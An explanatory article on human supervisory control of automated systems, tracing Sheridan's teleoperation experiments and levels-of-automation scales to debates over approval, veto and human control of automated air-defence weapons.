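# Human supervisory control of automated systems and its limits when an engagement leaves little time

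## Background: control loops, delay and automated weapons

In human supervisory control, a person sets goals for a computer, watches what it does and steps in when needed, while the computer handles the moment-to-moment control of a physical process. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed the idea from the 1960s on, at first for mechanical arms that an operator on Earth might one day use on the Moon. It later spread to aircraft, factories and power stations, and it is now the usual model for human oversight of automated weapons. Unlike the operator of a lunar arm, the supervisor of a weapon may have very little time to step in, because a missile may arrive within seconds.

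### Control loops and what delay does to them

A control loop is a repeated cycle of sensing, comparing and acting. Someone in a shower feels the water, compares it with the warmth they want, turns the tap and feels the water again. That last step closes the loop by providing feedback, which is information about the result of one action that guides the next. A person who turns the tap to a remembered mark and steps in without testing the water is acting "open loop".

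A bather who adjusts the shower taps by hand is using manual control. With a thermostatic mixing valve, the bather only sets the dial, and an element inside the valve swells as the water gets hotter and narrows the hot inlet. Automatic control of this kind dates back at least to the steam-engine governor of the eighteenth century, which McCandlish (1966) described as a mechanical decision-maker in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, an MIT thesis that Sheridan supervised. McCandlish wrote that people preferred such devices where the monitoring and decisions were simple, because the devices work quickly and do not tire. Humans kept the jobs whose decisions were complex and non-repetitive, or that called for skills nobody could define precisely. Much of the later argument about weapons is about whether a decision to fire is the kind to give to a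 machine or the kind to leave to a human.

A person in a manual control loop is one of its components and, like the others, takes time to respond. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) traces engineers' treatment of the person as a component to the 1940s, when Arnold Tustin in Britain and then a group in the United States described the human operators of tanks and aircraft with the same kind of equations they used for machines.

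A shower with a long pipe between the tap and the shower head shows why delay matters. The bather turns the tap towards hot but feels no change, because the pipe is still full of cold water, so they turn it further. When the hot water arrives, it reflects both turns and is scalding. They turn the tap back, feel no change, turn it back further, and some seconds later the water runs cold. Because the bather responds to the water they can feel without allowing for the water already in the pipe, the temperature overshoots the goal and then swings above and below it.

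*Teleoperation With Time Delay* (Penin and Matsumoto, 2002), a survey for Japan's National Aerospace Laboratory, explains how delay can make a control loop unstable. A loop normally pushes against its error, but if the delay lasts half as long as one full swing, the push arrives after the error has reversed and adds to it. If the corrections are strong, each swing is then larger than the last. The simplest remedy is to work slowly and keep the fast corrections weak, as a bather does by nudging the shower tap and waiting, but reaching the right setting then takes longer.

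### The experiments with remote manipulators

Remote manipulators began as tools for nuclear laboratories. Around 1945, Raymond Goertz and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States built arms that let an operator handle radioactive material inside a sealed "hot cell". The operator moved one arm outside the cell, and a mechanical linkage made a second arm inside copy the movement. Electrical and hydraulic drives soon replaced the linkage, and closed-circuit television replaced the viewing window. Sheridan observed in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that the operator could then be any distance away.

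Radio waves take about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so an operator on Earth must wait at least about 2.6 seconds to see the result of a movement there. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, put the round trip at five to six seconds if the signal passed through a relay satellite. Some engineers thought, before anyone had tested it, that such a delay would make remote manipulation impossible.

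Sheridan and William Ferrell, then his doctoral student, tested how delay affects remote manipulation. *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (Sheridan and Ferrell, 1963) describes an experiment in which the operator had to grasp a small block with a remote hand that could move in two directions. The operator could see the remote hand clearly but not the control that moved it. The experimenters set the delay at zero, 1.0, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds and measured how long the task took. *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965) extended the work to more complex tasks.

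Without prompting, most operators made a movement, stopped, waited to see its effect, and then made the next one. Ferrell called this "move-and-wait". It removes the risk of oscillation because the operator never tries to correct an error that an earlier movement is already correcting. The operator works open loop during each movement and closes the loop only at the pauses.

Delay makes a task take longer, and Ferrell could predict the extra time from trials without any delay. The predicted completion time is the undelayed time plus, for each corrective movement, the delay and a human reaction time, which the 1963 experiment set at 0.2 seconds. A task that needs ten corrections therefore takes about 34 seconds longer under a delay of 3.2 seconds. *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation* notes that completion time grows linearly with the delay.

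Ferrell's apparatus could only move in two directions and grip. Black, another of Sheridan's students, tested whether the result held for an arm with six independent movements. He delayed the picture by running one videotape through two recorders, the first recording from the camera and the second playing the tape back 3.5 seconds later. Three subjects stacked blocks, put a peg in a hole and fitted a drilled plate over a peg. They wore earphones playing white noise so that they could not hear the motors and work out what the arm was doing before they saw it. Move-and-wait worked again, and completion time again rose in proportion to the number of waits. Black also found that the delay most impaired final positioning, the part of each task that needed the greatest precision.

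Delays much shorter than those over a lunar distance can also produce these effects. *High-Level Teleoperation System for Aerial Exploration of Indoor Environments* credits Richard Held and colleagues with the finding that people essentially cannot adapt their movements to a delay as small as 0.3 seconds. Penin and Matsumoto credit a very similar result to Ferrell and his co-workers. In *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability*, Ichihara and Miura (2025) had eight students sew simulated tissue with a virtual surgical robot under delays of up to 0.3 seconds. Many of them resorted to move-and-wait at 0.2 and 0.3 seconds. Stitching errors rose even as the delay grew from zero to 0.1 seconds, apparently before the students noticed a problem, though Ichihara and Miura inferred this from blood flow in the brain and did not ask them. The exact thresholds deserve little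 weight, because usable data came from only seven people, none of them a surgeon. The move-and-wait habit is harder to doubt, since several laboratories have observed it over six decades.

One feature of all these tasks made the habit possible. A wooden block stays where it is while the operator waits.

### Moving the fast loop to the far end

Engineers have tried several ways to work around the delay. One is a predictive display, which shows the operator a computer model of the remote arm responding at once, before the real picture arrives. The display is only as good as the model. Penin and Matsumoto mention a paradox, known to specialists as the Roseborough dilemma, that if the model were nearly perfect, a programmer could write out the whole task beforehand and nobody would need to operate the arm by hand.

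Supervisory control instead has a computer next to the remote arm close the fast control loop, using its own sensors and with no transmission delay. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) described this approach in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation* for complicated work on the Moon or beyond, commanded from Earth. The person sends the computer goals and instructions from time to time and looks at the results. The transmission delay remains, but it now falls between instructions, where a few seconds do little damage.

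McCandlish had already tried a small version on a PDP-1, an early computer with a screen. Subjects used two knobs to steer a pair of fingers, pick up a block and put it in a hole. They could hand over the delicate parts to one of three automatic routines. The first gripped and lifted the block, the second felt along the ground for the hole, and the third set the block down and let go. While a routine ran, the program ignored the knobs, but the subject could switch the routine off at any moment and take over. McCandlish concluded cautiously that supervision had some advantages where the task was hard to do by direct control. In the same series of experiments, people who saw the scene only intermittently seemed to perform no worse than those who watched it continuously.

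Operators of remote machines today describe the same difference between steering and supervising. *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency* reports interviews in which operators who steered a machine directly tolerated delays of at most two seconds, while those who gave it higher-level commands accepted longer ones. One ocean engineer had worked with a remote command team at delays of 7 to 15 seconds for low-level commands and 24 hours for high-level objectives.

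Supervision itself takes work, because the person must put the task into terms that the machine can execute. A supervisor who cannot say exactly what is wanted gains little from a fast machine. McCandlish quoted a warning that the closer the instructions come to ordinary human language, the more work the person must do to fit them to the formal system.

Distance was the first reason for supervisory control. Sheridan recalled that it also proved useful when the communication channel had no delay, because a mechanical arm about to hit something or drop its load had to react faster than its operator could. The operator's slower reaction, rather than distance, is the reason that carries over to weapons, whose operators may sit a few metres from the machine.

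### Engagements

An engagement is the sequence from selecting a target to the weapon's effect on it. In air and missile defence, the target is often itself a weapon, already in flight towards the defenders. For decades, armed forces have fielded defences with modes that can complete this sequence without waiting for a person to act. Warships carry rapid-fire guns of this kind, such as the American Phalanx, in service since 1980. Some air-defence batteries have an automatic mode, and some armoured vehicles carry launchers that shoot down incoming anti-tank rockets.

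A gun like Phalanx is built around a control loop. Its radar measures where the target is and where the shells are going, a computer calculates the error, motors turn the barrel, and the radar measures again. During the Second World War, many gunners tracked targets by eye and hand, and their reaction times added lag. Few people would now want to return that work to a person. Sheridan's scheme assigns tracking to the machine because a person in the loop would add delay, which is also why the lunar arm was to grip blocks on its own.

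The comparison with the lunar arm fails in two ways. First, an incoming missile keeps moving while the operator waits, so move-and-wait does not work against it. An unsure operator in Ferrell's laboratory could wait for one more picture and lose only time, but a ship's crew that waits may lose the chance to fire. Second, nobody can correct a shot that has already struck the wrong aircraft. The manipulator experiments measured how well people steer and how long they take, but did not test whether a person can judge, once and quickly, whether a machine should go ahead.

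That judgement is a different task from aiming. It requires deciding what the object is, whether it is hostile, who else is nearby and whether the rules in force allow a shot. These decisions are closer to the complex ones that McCandlish left to humans than to the work of a steam governor. Supervisory control assigns them to the person and the fast loop to the machine, which is sensible as long as the person has time to make them. When the machine must act within seconds or less, what can a human supervisor still decide?

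## How Sheridan's supervisory control is built

The point at which a person's decisions enter the machine's work determines what a supervisor can still decide. Sheridan took the term "supervisory control" from the way managers supervise their staff. A manager gives general directions, the staff turn them into detailed actions, and the manager gets back a summary of the results. According to Sheridan and Hennessy's *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop of nine specialists, how closely the manager must be involved depends on how capable the staff are.

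### A strict definition and a looser one

In the strict sense of supervisory control, one or more people set a computer's starting conditions, adjust it now and then and receive information from it. The computer closes a control loop through its own sensors and effectors, which are parts that act on the world, such as motors or grippers. In the looser sense, the computer only has to condense a mass of data into one display, or expand a short command into many detailed actions, even if it gets no immediate feedback on them. It need not close a loop.

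A ship's computer that merges several radars' reports into one map of nearby aircraft meets only the looser definition of supervisory control, because the crew still aim and fire the guns, even if the map influences every decision they make. A gun that corrects its own aim by radar, as Phalanx does, meets the strict definition.

Under the strict definition, the computer needs only what Sheridan and Hennessy call "blanket authorization" from the supervisor to respond to new information, so it can react to events the person has not yet seen. They add that the two arrangements may look the same to the supervisor, who sees and acts only through the computer. Someone who does not know whether a machine is following a fixed sequence or responding to what it senses will have trouble predicting its next action.

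Supervisory control can be simple. In Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest case, a lift operator sees a passenger about to step in and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing.

### From one operator to a crew

Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, built up supervisory control in a series of block diagrams. The first has two blocks, a human operator and a controlled process. The operator reads displays and works controls, as in the manual control of a shower tap. The next diagram adds a decision aid, which answers the operator's questions and gives advice but does not act on the process. The aid can be a computer or another person, such as a coach shouting advice to an athlete.

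In Sheridan's model of supervisory control, a computer sits between the operator and the process, creating two loops. In the inner loop, the computer senses the process and acts on it. In the outer loop, the operator instructs the computer and looks at what it reports. The inner loop can run many times while the outer loop runs once.

Sheridan then divides the computer into two parts. The human-interactive computer takes the person's instructions and presents information in a usable form. The task-interactive computer senses and controls the process. One human-interactive computer may serve many task-interactive ones, as when a single control room coordinates a set of automatic machines.

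A gap usually separates the two computers. It may come from distance, as with the lunar arm, from a channel with too little bandwidth to carry all the sensor data, or from a central computer that has to attend to many machines in turn, even if they are all in the same building. The task-interactive computer has to work on its own while the gap lasts. Sheridan and Hennessy note that this separation is efficient in normal operation but can make it very hard for the supervisor to work out the system's state in abnormal conditions.

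The human-interactive computer has two parts. One passes on commands and coordinates the machines, and the other is the decision aid, which advises the operator. Sheridan compared them to an organisation's command staff and its research staff. The first computer decision aids helped with medical diagnosis, the search for minerals and the configuration of computer systems, all tasks with little time pressure. In 1984 engineers were still only planning to use them in nuclear power stations and for blowouts at gas wells, where the operator is short of time and lives are at risk.

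Another diagram adds a second operator. If this person only gives advice, they occupy the same place as the decision aid. If they can also give commands, the two operators can give the machine conflicting instructions. Sheridan called this arrangement perhaps the simplest model of a multi-person command and control system.

### What the supervisor does

Sheridan's 1984 report lists six functions: planning, teaching the computer, monitoring it, discovering when it has failed or finished, intervening, and learning from experience. The workshop report of the same year lists five, because it does not treat discovering failure as a separate function. Sheridan's *Automation* again lists six, with "diagnosing" between monitoring and intervening. The longer list is more useful for a fast system, because noticing that something has gone wrong takes time in addition to the time needed to fix it.

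In **planning**, which comes before the automatic action, the person decides what the machine should achieve and avoid. Sheridan was sceptical that people can state this exactly. Control theory assumes a formula that gives the value of every possible outcome, but real operators seldom if ever have one, and they often do not know what they want until they see what they can get. Computers can help with parts of planning. Leon Charny, one of Sheridan's students, asked people to find the path with the highest total reward through a grid of points that carried different rewards. People did poorly by eye alone, but much better when they picked a few points for the path to pass through and the computer calculated the best route between them.

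**Teaching** also happens before the machine runs. The person translates the plan into commands or rules that the machine can execute. Sheridan suggested that the computer should display a table of what it would do in every situation, with the strength of the rule behind each entry. The person could see how the computer had interpreted the instructions and add rules where the existing ones were weak.

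In another of the group's experiments, Frank Laritz tested how well rules taught in this way work. He had five people experiment with a sealed box of resistors that had two inputs, two outputs and four possible faults. They wrote rules for identifying the fault from the readings, using words such as "high" and "low", and specified which numbers each word covered. A computer then applied the rules to 13 test cases. Under the same scoring method, one person's rules gave the right answer in all 13 cases and another's in only six.

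Laritz next wrote rules himself for a more complex box with eight possible faults. They were right in all nine tests with a single complete fault or none. With two faults at once they were right in 18 of 28 cases, and with partial faults in four of eight. He had learned the box's behaviour from single, complete faults, and his rules were least reliable in situations he had not experienced. The experiment was tiny, but anyone who writes firing rules in peacetime also has to write them for situations they have not experienced.

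During **monitoring**, the supervisor watches the automatic action and makes small adjustments, such as changing a target temperature, while the computer stays in control. **Detecting failure or completion** happens at the same time, but requires the supervisor to judge whether the machine has finished, has stalled or is doing the wrong thing.

**Intervening** means breaking into the inner loop to stop a task, start a different one or take over by hand. Sheridan and Hennessy describe two errors. People may intervene too rarely, because the system has always worked before or because they cannot cope with the situation. They may also intervene too often, because the system has failed before, because they do not understand what it will do if left alone, or because they like to be involved.

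Designers sometimes give a machine, rather than the supervisor, the first response to an emergency. In a nuclear power station, automatic safeguards respond to the most extreme faults, for example by injecting coolant at high pressure. The operators take the follow-up actions and handle the less threatening faults. This precedent applies only partly to weapons, because the reactor's safeguards are meant to put the plant into a safer state even after a false alarm, while an automatic gun that responds to a false alarm can kill someone.

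**Learning** comes afterwards, when the supervisor reviews what happened and changes the next plan. Feedback from learning to planning is slow, feedback from an intervention to new instructions is faster, and the small adjustments made while monitoring are fastest. Only monitoring, detection and intervention have to keep pace with the machine, because planning and teaching finish before it acts and learning can wait until it has stopped.

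### The SUPERMAN experiment

The early case for supervisory control rested on transmission delay. In their 1979 report *Superman*, Thurston Brooks and Sheridan tested whether supervisory control also helped when there was no delay. Brooks, a master's student under Sheridan, connected a computer to a type of mechanical arm from Argonne National Laboratory that had six independent movements. The operator worked from television pictures and could teach the computer a routine by moving the arm through it and pressing buttons to record each position.

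The routine for removing a nut shows how the two loops divided the work. The operator moved the hand to the nut and pressed a button. The computer then gripped the nut, turned it half a revolution and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a set force, the nut was still on the bolt and the computer turned it again; otherwise, the nut was free. The operator supplied the location and the goal, and the computer closed the loop by measuring force.

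Brooks compared this arrangement with four kinds of manual control:

- a "master" arm that the operator moved by hand and the remote arm copied, with the forces on the remote arm fed back to the operator's hand;
- the same pair of arms without force feedback;
- a joystick that set the speed of movement;
- switches that moved one joint or direction at a time.

Subjects did six tasks based on undersea work: fetching a tool, putting it back, removing a nut, sorting 13 blocks into two buckets, opening or closing a valve, and digging. They did them with one camera view and with two, five times under each condition. Of the seven subjects, four had about 20 hours of training, two had three hours, and the seventh, Brooks himself, had more than 200 hours of practice. Three subjects did each of the first four tasks, but only one did the valve and digging tasks.

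The full design required 1,120 runs. Brooks cut it to 680, partly because fetching and returning a tool took the computer the same time whichever manual control the operator had been using. For the nut and the valve, he calculated the supervised time by adding the computer's fixed working time to the time subjects had needed to reach the object under manual control. Some of the supervisory control results are therefore sums of two measurements rather than timings of complete runs.

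In a later paper on the same work, *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan concluded that supervisory control outperformed three of the four manual methods overall. The fourth, a master arm with force feedback, was slightly faster, but its users made more errors. Results varied by task, and in sorting and digging, master arms both with and without force feedback were faster than supervisory control. The computer helped untrained people more than trained people. Brooks ran no significance tests, so the small differences deserve little weight.

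Supervision also produced an error that manual control could not. In the sorting task, subjects occasionally pressed the wrong button, and the inner loop correctly followed the mistaken instruction, carrying the block to the wrong bucket. With a wooden block, this mistake wastes a few seconds.

Brooks also tested what happens when a person has to intervene. The computer moved a pen, and when the pen crossed into a marked circle, the subject had to take control and steer it around an imaginary wall. Both subjects strayed from the best path just after taking over and again at sharp turns. The errors reached 7.2 inches (18 centimetres) for one and 3.5 inches (9 centimetres) for the other. Brooks and Sheridan thought these errors were too large to come from the equipment alone and attributed them partly to reaction time. Two people are too few to give a general figure, but the test shows why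 a "stop" or "take over" button does not by itself guarantee a timely or accurate intervention.

### When the person and the computer disagree

In each of Sheridan's diagrams, the operator has an internal model, a representation of how the process works and what state it is in. The computers have models too. A task-interactive computer may use one to estimate quantities its sensors cannot measure directly, and a decision aid uses one to work out its advice. The designer had another model when building the system, and Sheridan and Hennessy warn that it may not match the finished machine.

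Sheridan distinguished how definite a model is, which he called its knowledge and measured in bits, from how accurate it is. For example, a new radar contact could be one of four things: a hostile missile, a hostile aircraft, a friendly aircraft or an airliner. A model that treats all four as equally likely has no knowledge. A model that puts all its probability on "hostile missile" has log₂ 4, or 2 bits, even if the contact is an airliner, because the measure doesn't depend on whether the model is right.

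Sheridan called the second property calibration, the match between one model's expectations and another's, or between a model and the truth. One of his measures of mismatch is the sum of q log₂ (q/p) over all possibilities, where p is the probability in the model under test and q is the probability in the reference. If the contact is certainly an airliner and the probability of that in the model under test is 0.01, the mismatch is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If the probability in the model is zero, the mismatch is infinite.

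In practice, the infinite value means that a computer using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, cannot recover a possibility that its designers left out of the model. The rule multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the new evidence. A probability of 0.01 can grow as evidence comes in, but an omitted possibility has a probability of zero, which stays at zero however much radar data arrives. A person who has thought of that possibility may be the only part of the system that can add it.

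A supervisor who misunderstands what a machine can do may give it the wrong instructions or fail to use it at all. If the computer takes a correct action for reasons it does not display, the supervisor may think it has made an error and stop it. If the computer is wrong and the supervisor relies entirely on its display, the supervisor's model may agree with the computer's and be wrong too. Sheridan and Hennessy mention a proposal to tell operators why the designers chose particular equipment and procedures, so that in an emergency operators can judge whether it is safe to depart from them. Such explanations help only if the operator has absorbed them beforehand. If the supervisor's model and the computer's disagree during a fast engagement, there may be no time to find out which is right.

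### A ship's missile defence, block by block

An imaginary ship shows how the parts fit together. It is an illustration of Sheridan's diagrams and does not describe any navy's equipment.

| Part of the architecture | On the imaginary ship |
|---|---|
| Objectives | Orders to protect the ship and not to endanger civilian or friendly aircraft |
| Operators | The captain and an air-defence officer, both able to give commands |
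| Human-interactive computer | A console that accepts firing rules, shows the situation and passes on commands |
| Decision aid | A program in the console that ranks contacts by threat and suggests a response |
| Gap | Limited capacity to show and examine every contact from every gun at once |
| Task-interactive computers | One in each gun mount, connected to its radar and motors |
| Controlled process | The aiming and firing of the guns |
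| Environmental objects | Missiles, other aircraft, and waves that reflect radar |

The day before the ship enters a dangerous strait, the captain and the officer plan by studying airline routes and the expected movements of friendly aircraft. They decide that the guns may fire automatically only at objects to the north that fly below 100 metres, approach the ship and travel faster than 250 metres per second. They then teach the system by entering these limits at the console, which displays which kinds of contact would trigger a shot. The officer notices that a friendly fighter returning low and fast from the north would meet every condition, and adds a rule that blocks fire at any aircraft sending a valid friendly signal.

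In the strait, the officer monitors the contacts and makes small changes, such as narrowing the northern sector when a helicopter takes off. When a contact meets all the conditions, the nearest mount's computer points the gun, opens fire, measures the error and corrects the aim. The officer takes no part in this inner loop. The console shows that the mount is firing.

The officer must now detect whether the action has succeeded, failed or gone wrong. The contact may disappear from the radar, the gun may jam, or the mount may keep shooting at falling debris. The officer can intervene by ordering the mount to hold fire or by assigning the target to another mount. The captain can do the same, so the two must agree beforehand whose order takes precedence.

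Afterwards the crew learn from the recording by comparing what the mount's radar measured, what the console displayed and what the officer believed at each moment. If the officer thought the gun was firing at one contact when it was firing at another, the crew have found a mismatch between two models and can change the display, the training or the rules before the next passage.

The people on this ship made their most important decisions before there was a target, when they chose which kinds of object the guns could attack, and where. They did not judge whether this particular object was a missile.

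### Approval inside the inner loop

Suppose the captain now requires the officer to approve every shot. The mount still tracks the contact, but its computer must then send a request to the console. The officer has to notice the request, judge the contact and press a button, and the console has to send the answer back before the gun can fire. One pass through the outer loop has become a step within the inner loop. In engineering terms, the two are in series, because the machine cannot go on to fire until the officer has finished.

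Each approval adds time, much as Ferrell found that each pause to look added a delay and a reaction time with the delayed manipulator. If the machine's own work takes *m* seconds, each approval takes the person *h* seconds, and the engagement requires *n* separately approved shots, the total is *m* + *nh* seconds. With invented figures of 6 seconds for the machine, 3 seconds for each approval and three shots, the engagement takes 15 seconds, compared with 6 without the approvals.

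That sum is too high if the mount keeps tracking the target and turning the gun while the officer decides, as it can in practice. Approval then delays only the firing. If the officer takes 3 seconds to decide and the gun takes 2 seconds to turn during that time, approval delays the first shot by only 1 second. Approving a target once, instead of each shot at it, would also remove the repeated waits.

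Requiring an officer to approve each shot defeats the purpose of the architecture, because a sequence that has to be fast must then wait for a human response. But it lets the officer judge the actual contact and use information that nobody had when the crew wrote the rules the day before, such as a radio call from a pilot in trouble.

SUPERMAN had already combined both ways of working. An operator testing a new routine could make the computer stop after each command and wait for a button press. In normal running, the computer went from one command to the next by itself, and at some points the operator could press a button to send it down a different path.

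## Approval, veto and delegation

When the operator does nothing, SUPERMAN's arm waits in one mode and carries on in the other. If a crew are slow, distracted or unsure, a weapon that waits will not fire, while one that carries on will fire a shot they never chose. Engineers usually place this difference on a scale of automation that Sheridan helped to write for undersea robots in 1978.

### The ten levels of automation

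Early attempts to divide work between people and machines listed the strengths of each. In the best-known list, which the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1951, people's strengths include improvising and exercising judgement, while machines' strengths include responding quickly to control signals. The list is little help with a decision to fire at an incoming missile, because that decision requires both judgement and a quick response.

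Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers could share control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their report contained a scale of ten levels, from a person working alone to a computer working alone. Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or it was not. The wording that Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, reprinted from a later paper runs roughly as follows:

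| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always tells the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
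| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

The numbers rank the levels but do not measure an amount of automation, so level 6 is not twice as automated as level 3. The steps between levels also change different things. From level 2 to level 4, the person sees fewer options at each step. At level 5 the computer acts only if the person approves, whereas at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action. From level 7 upwards, the person has delegated the action entirely, and the levels differ only in what the computer reports. Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, notes that the scale mostly describes who has authority over the final decision.

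The wording of level 6 has also changed. In the 1978 version, the computer informs the person in plenty of time to stop the action. By 2000, the wording gave the person only a restricted time to veto it. The change matters for weapons because there is often too little time for the 1978 version when a gun must stop an incoming missile, though there is usually enough when an undersea arm is about to turn a valve.

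### Levels for each stage of the work

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. They advised designers to choose the levels mainly by their effect on how well people perform, and then to consider the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

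A single number can obscure how automated each stage is. Suppose that on the imaginary ship a radar finds a contact, a computer classifies it as a missile, the officer approves and the gun fires. The choice of action is at level 5, but gathering, analysis and firing are almost fully automatic. If a lookout instead identifies the contact through binoculars and the officer approves on the lookout's word, the choice is still at level 5, but the crew have their own evidence about the object rather than only the computer's.

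The four-stage model therefore raises the question of whether the person who approves a shot can also check the classification behind it. The word "approval" tends to obscure this question.

### What silence means

A system that requires approval fires only if a person says yes, while a system subject to veto fires unless a person says no in time. Both can have the same radar, console and officer, and they give the same result whenever the officer answers promptly. If no answer comes, only the system subject to veto fires.

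| | The person answers in time | The person is silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval** | "Yes" causes a shot; "no" prevents it | No shot |
| **Veto** | "No" prevents a shot; "yes" changes nothing | Shot |

An officer who does not respond to the computer may agree with it, may still be thinking, may not have noticed the request, may be hurt, or may have said "no" into a broken radio. The computer cannot distinguish between these cases, so it holds fire in all of them if it needs the officer's approval, and treats silence as consent in all of them if the officer has only a veto.

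Some invented figures illustrate how approval and veto differ when the officer cannot always answer in time. Suppose the computer proposes firing at 100 contacts, of which 95 are missiles and five are friendly aircraft. The officer answers in time for 80 per cent of each group and is always right. Under approval, the ship fires at 76 missiles, lets 19 go by and fires at no friendly aircraft. Under a veto, it fires at all 95 missiles and at one friendly aircraft. If the officer answers in time for only 20 per cent of each group, the ship lets 76 missiles go by under approval and fires at four friendly aircraft under a veto.

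Whether approval or veto is safer depends on how often the computer is wrong and how bad each kind of error is, and the ten-level scale includes neither. When most contacts are missiles, a crew will want the veto. If half the contacts were airliners and the officer answered 80 per cent of the time, a system under veto would shoot at ten airliners in every 100 contacts. This example optimistically assumes that the officer never gives a wrong answer, and it leaves open whether a veto avoids the time limit that makes approval difficult.

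### In, on and out of the loop

Military and diplomatic discussions mostly use three phrases instead of ten levels. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, defines an "in-the-loop" weapon as one that needs a person's action to work. An "on-the-loop" weapon can make some decisions by itself, but a person can always intervene. An "out-of-the-loop" weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without human intervention.

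Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, wanted to replace the argument over which weapons are "autonomous" with a description of what the person does. Sharkey (2016), in *Staying in the loop*, proposed levels of human supervisory control for this purpose. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, a short paper for states discussing such weapons under a United Nations convention, set out five and judged each of them. The three schemes line up roughly like this:

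| Ten-level scale | Usual phrase | Sharkey's level | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no help | In the loop | 1: a person deliberates about the target before any attack | Ideal |
| 2–3: several options | In the loop | 2: a program lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 4–5: one suggestion, then approval | In the loop | 3: a program selects the target and a person must approve | Unacceptable |
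| 6: veto | On the loop | 4: a person has a limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
| 7–10: delegation | Out of the loop | 5: a program selects and attacks without a person | Unacceptable |

The rows match less well than the table suggests. *Warfare* gives the example of a sentry gun that shoots at anything moving in an area. A commander can switch the gun off, so in one sense a person can always intervene, but the entry classes it as out of the loop because it selects and attacks targets by itself. The entry describes the difference between "on" and "out of" the loop as mostly one of degree.

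In some of these cases, the time available is a better guide to whether an operator is on the loop than the presence of an off switch. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, says an operator on the loop must have situational awareness, enough time to intervene, and a communication link or controls to do it with. An operator with an off switch may meet only the last condition. By that test, the operator of a weapon could be on the loop against a slow boat and out of the loop against a fast missile, even with the weapon's settings unchanged.

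*Warfare* also classes a self-aiming rifle as an on-the-loop system. A person selects the target and the rifle times the shot. On the ten-level scale this looks more like approval given slightly early, since the rifle does nothing until someone has chosen a target. The entry uses "semi-autonomous" as another name for on-the-loop systems, but US Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, uses it for weapons that attack only targets a person has selected. Two people can therefore agree that a weapon should be "semi-autonomous" while one means a veto and the other means approval.

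John Hawley, a US Army psychologist, uses the phrases differently again in *Patriot Wars* (2017), treating "on-the-loop control" as another term for supervisory control. Sheridan's sense of supervisory control is wider and covers both of SUPERMAN's operating modes, because the computer closed the inner loop in both.

Sharkey's scheme differs most from Sheridan's because it grades how well the person can think as well as who acts. A wartime gunner who fires by eye at a partly visible aircraft is at level 1 of Sheridan's ten levels, since no computer helps. But the gunner does not meet Sharkey's level 1, which requires full awareness of the situation, time to deliberate about the target and the likely harm, and a way to call off the attack.

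For the same reason, Sharkey draws the important boundary earlier, at the point where a program proposes a single target. An operator's silence blocks an attack at his level 3 and allows it at level 4, but he rejects both levels. He argues that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it against other evidence, makes people likely to approve the target. He also objects that a veto system undermines the presumptions in the laws of war that protect civilians, because the attack goes ahead unless somebody stops it. This second objection would stand even if operators had no bias.

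Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) keep Sharkey's five levels, slightly changed, but propose "if-then" rules instead of a single verdict on each level. The "if" part describes the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it will do its task. The "then" part states which level of human control the law should require for that use. This addresses a weakness of fixed rankings, which would treat an automatic gun far out at sea the same as one beside an airport because their level of automation is the same, though few people would want the same rule for both.

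### What a level leaves out

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, who study teams of people and robots, object that level scales treat a job as separate tasks to share out, when the tasks depend on one another. The officer needs an accurate radar track to approve correctly, the computer's next step depends on the officer's answer, and the captain may be giving an order at the same moment. Assigning each task does not ensure that whoever does it gets what they need from the others. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues propose that designers start with these dependencies and ask what each party must be able to see, predict and direct in the other.

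Shneiderman (2020) objects to placing automation and human control on a single scale, because doing so implies that more of one must mean less of the other. He proposes a separate scale for each, so that a design can aim high on both. A thermostatic shower valve is a simple example, since most bathers get the temperature they want more reliably with it than with two taps. Whether a weapon can do as well is harder to say, because a bather can take as long as they like to adjust the valve, while an engagement may leave the operator little time.

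Some critics would abandon the levels. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning question the scales' value for predicting how people perform in complex work and for designing highly automated systems. Cummings accepts that the levels are imperfect and don't cover collaboration well enough, but thinks they gave engineers a language for comparing designs.

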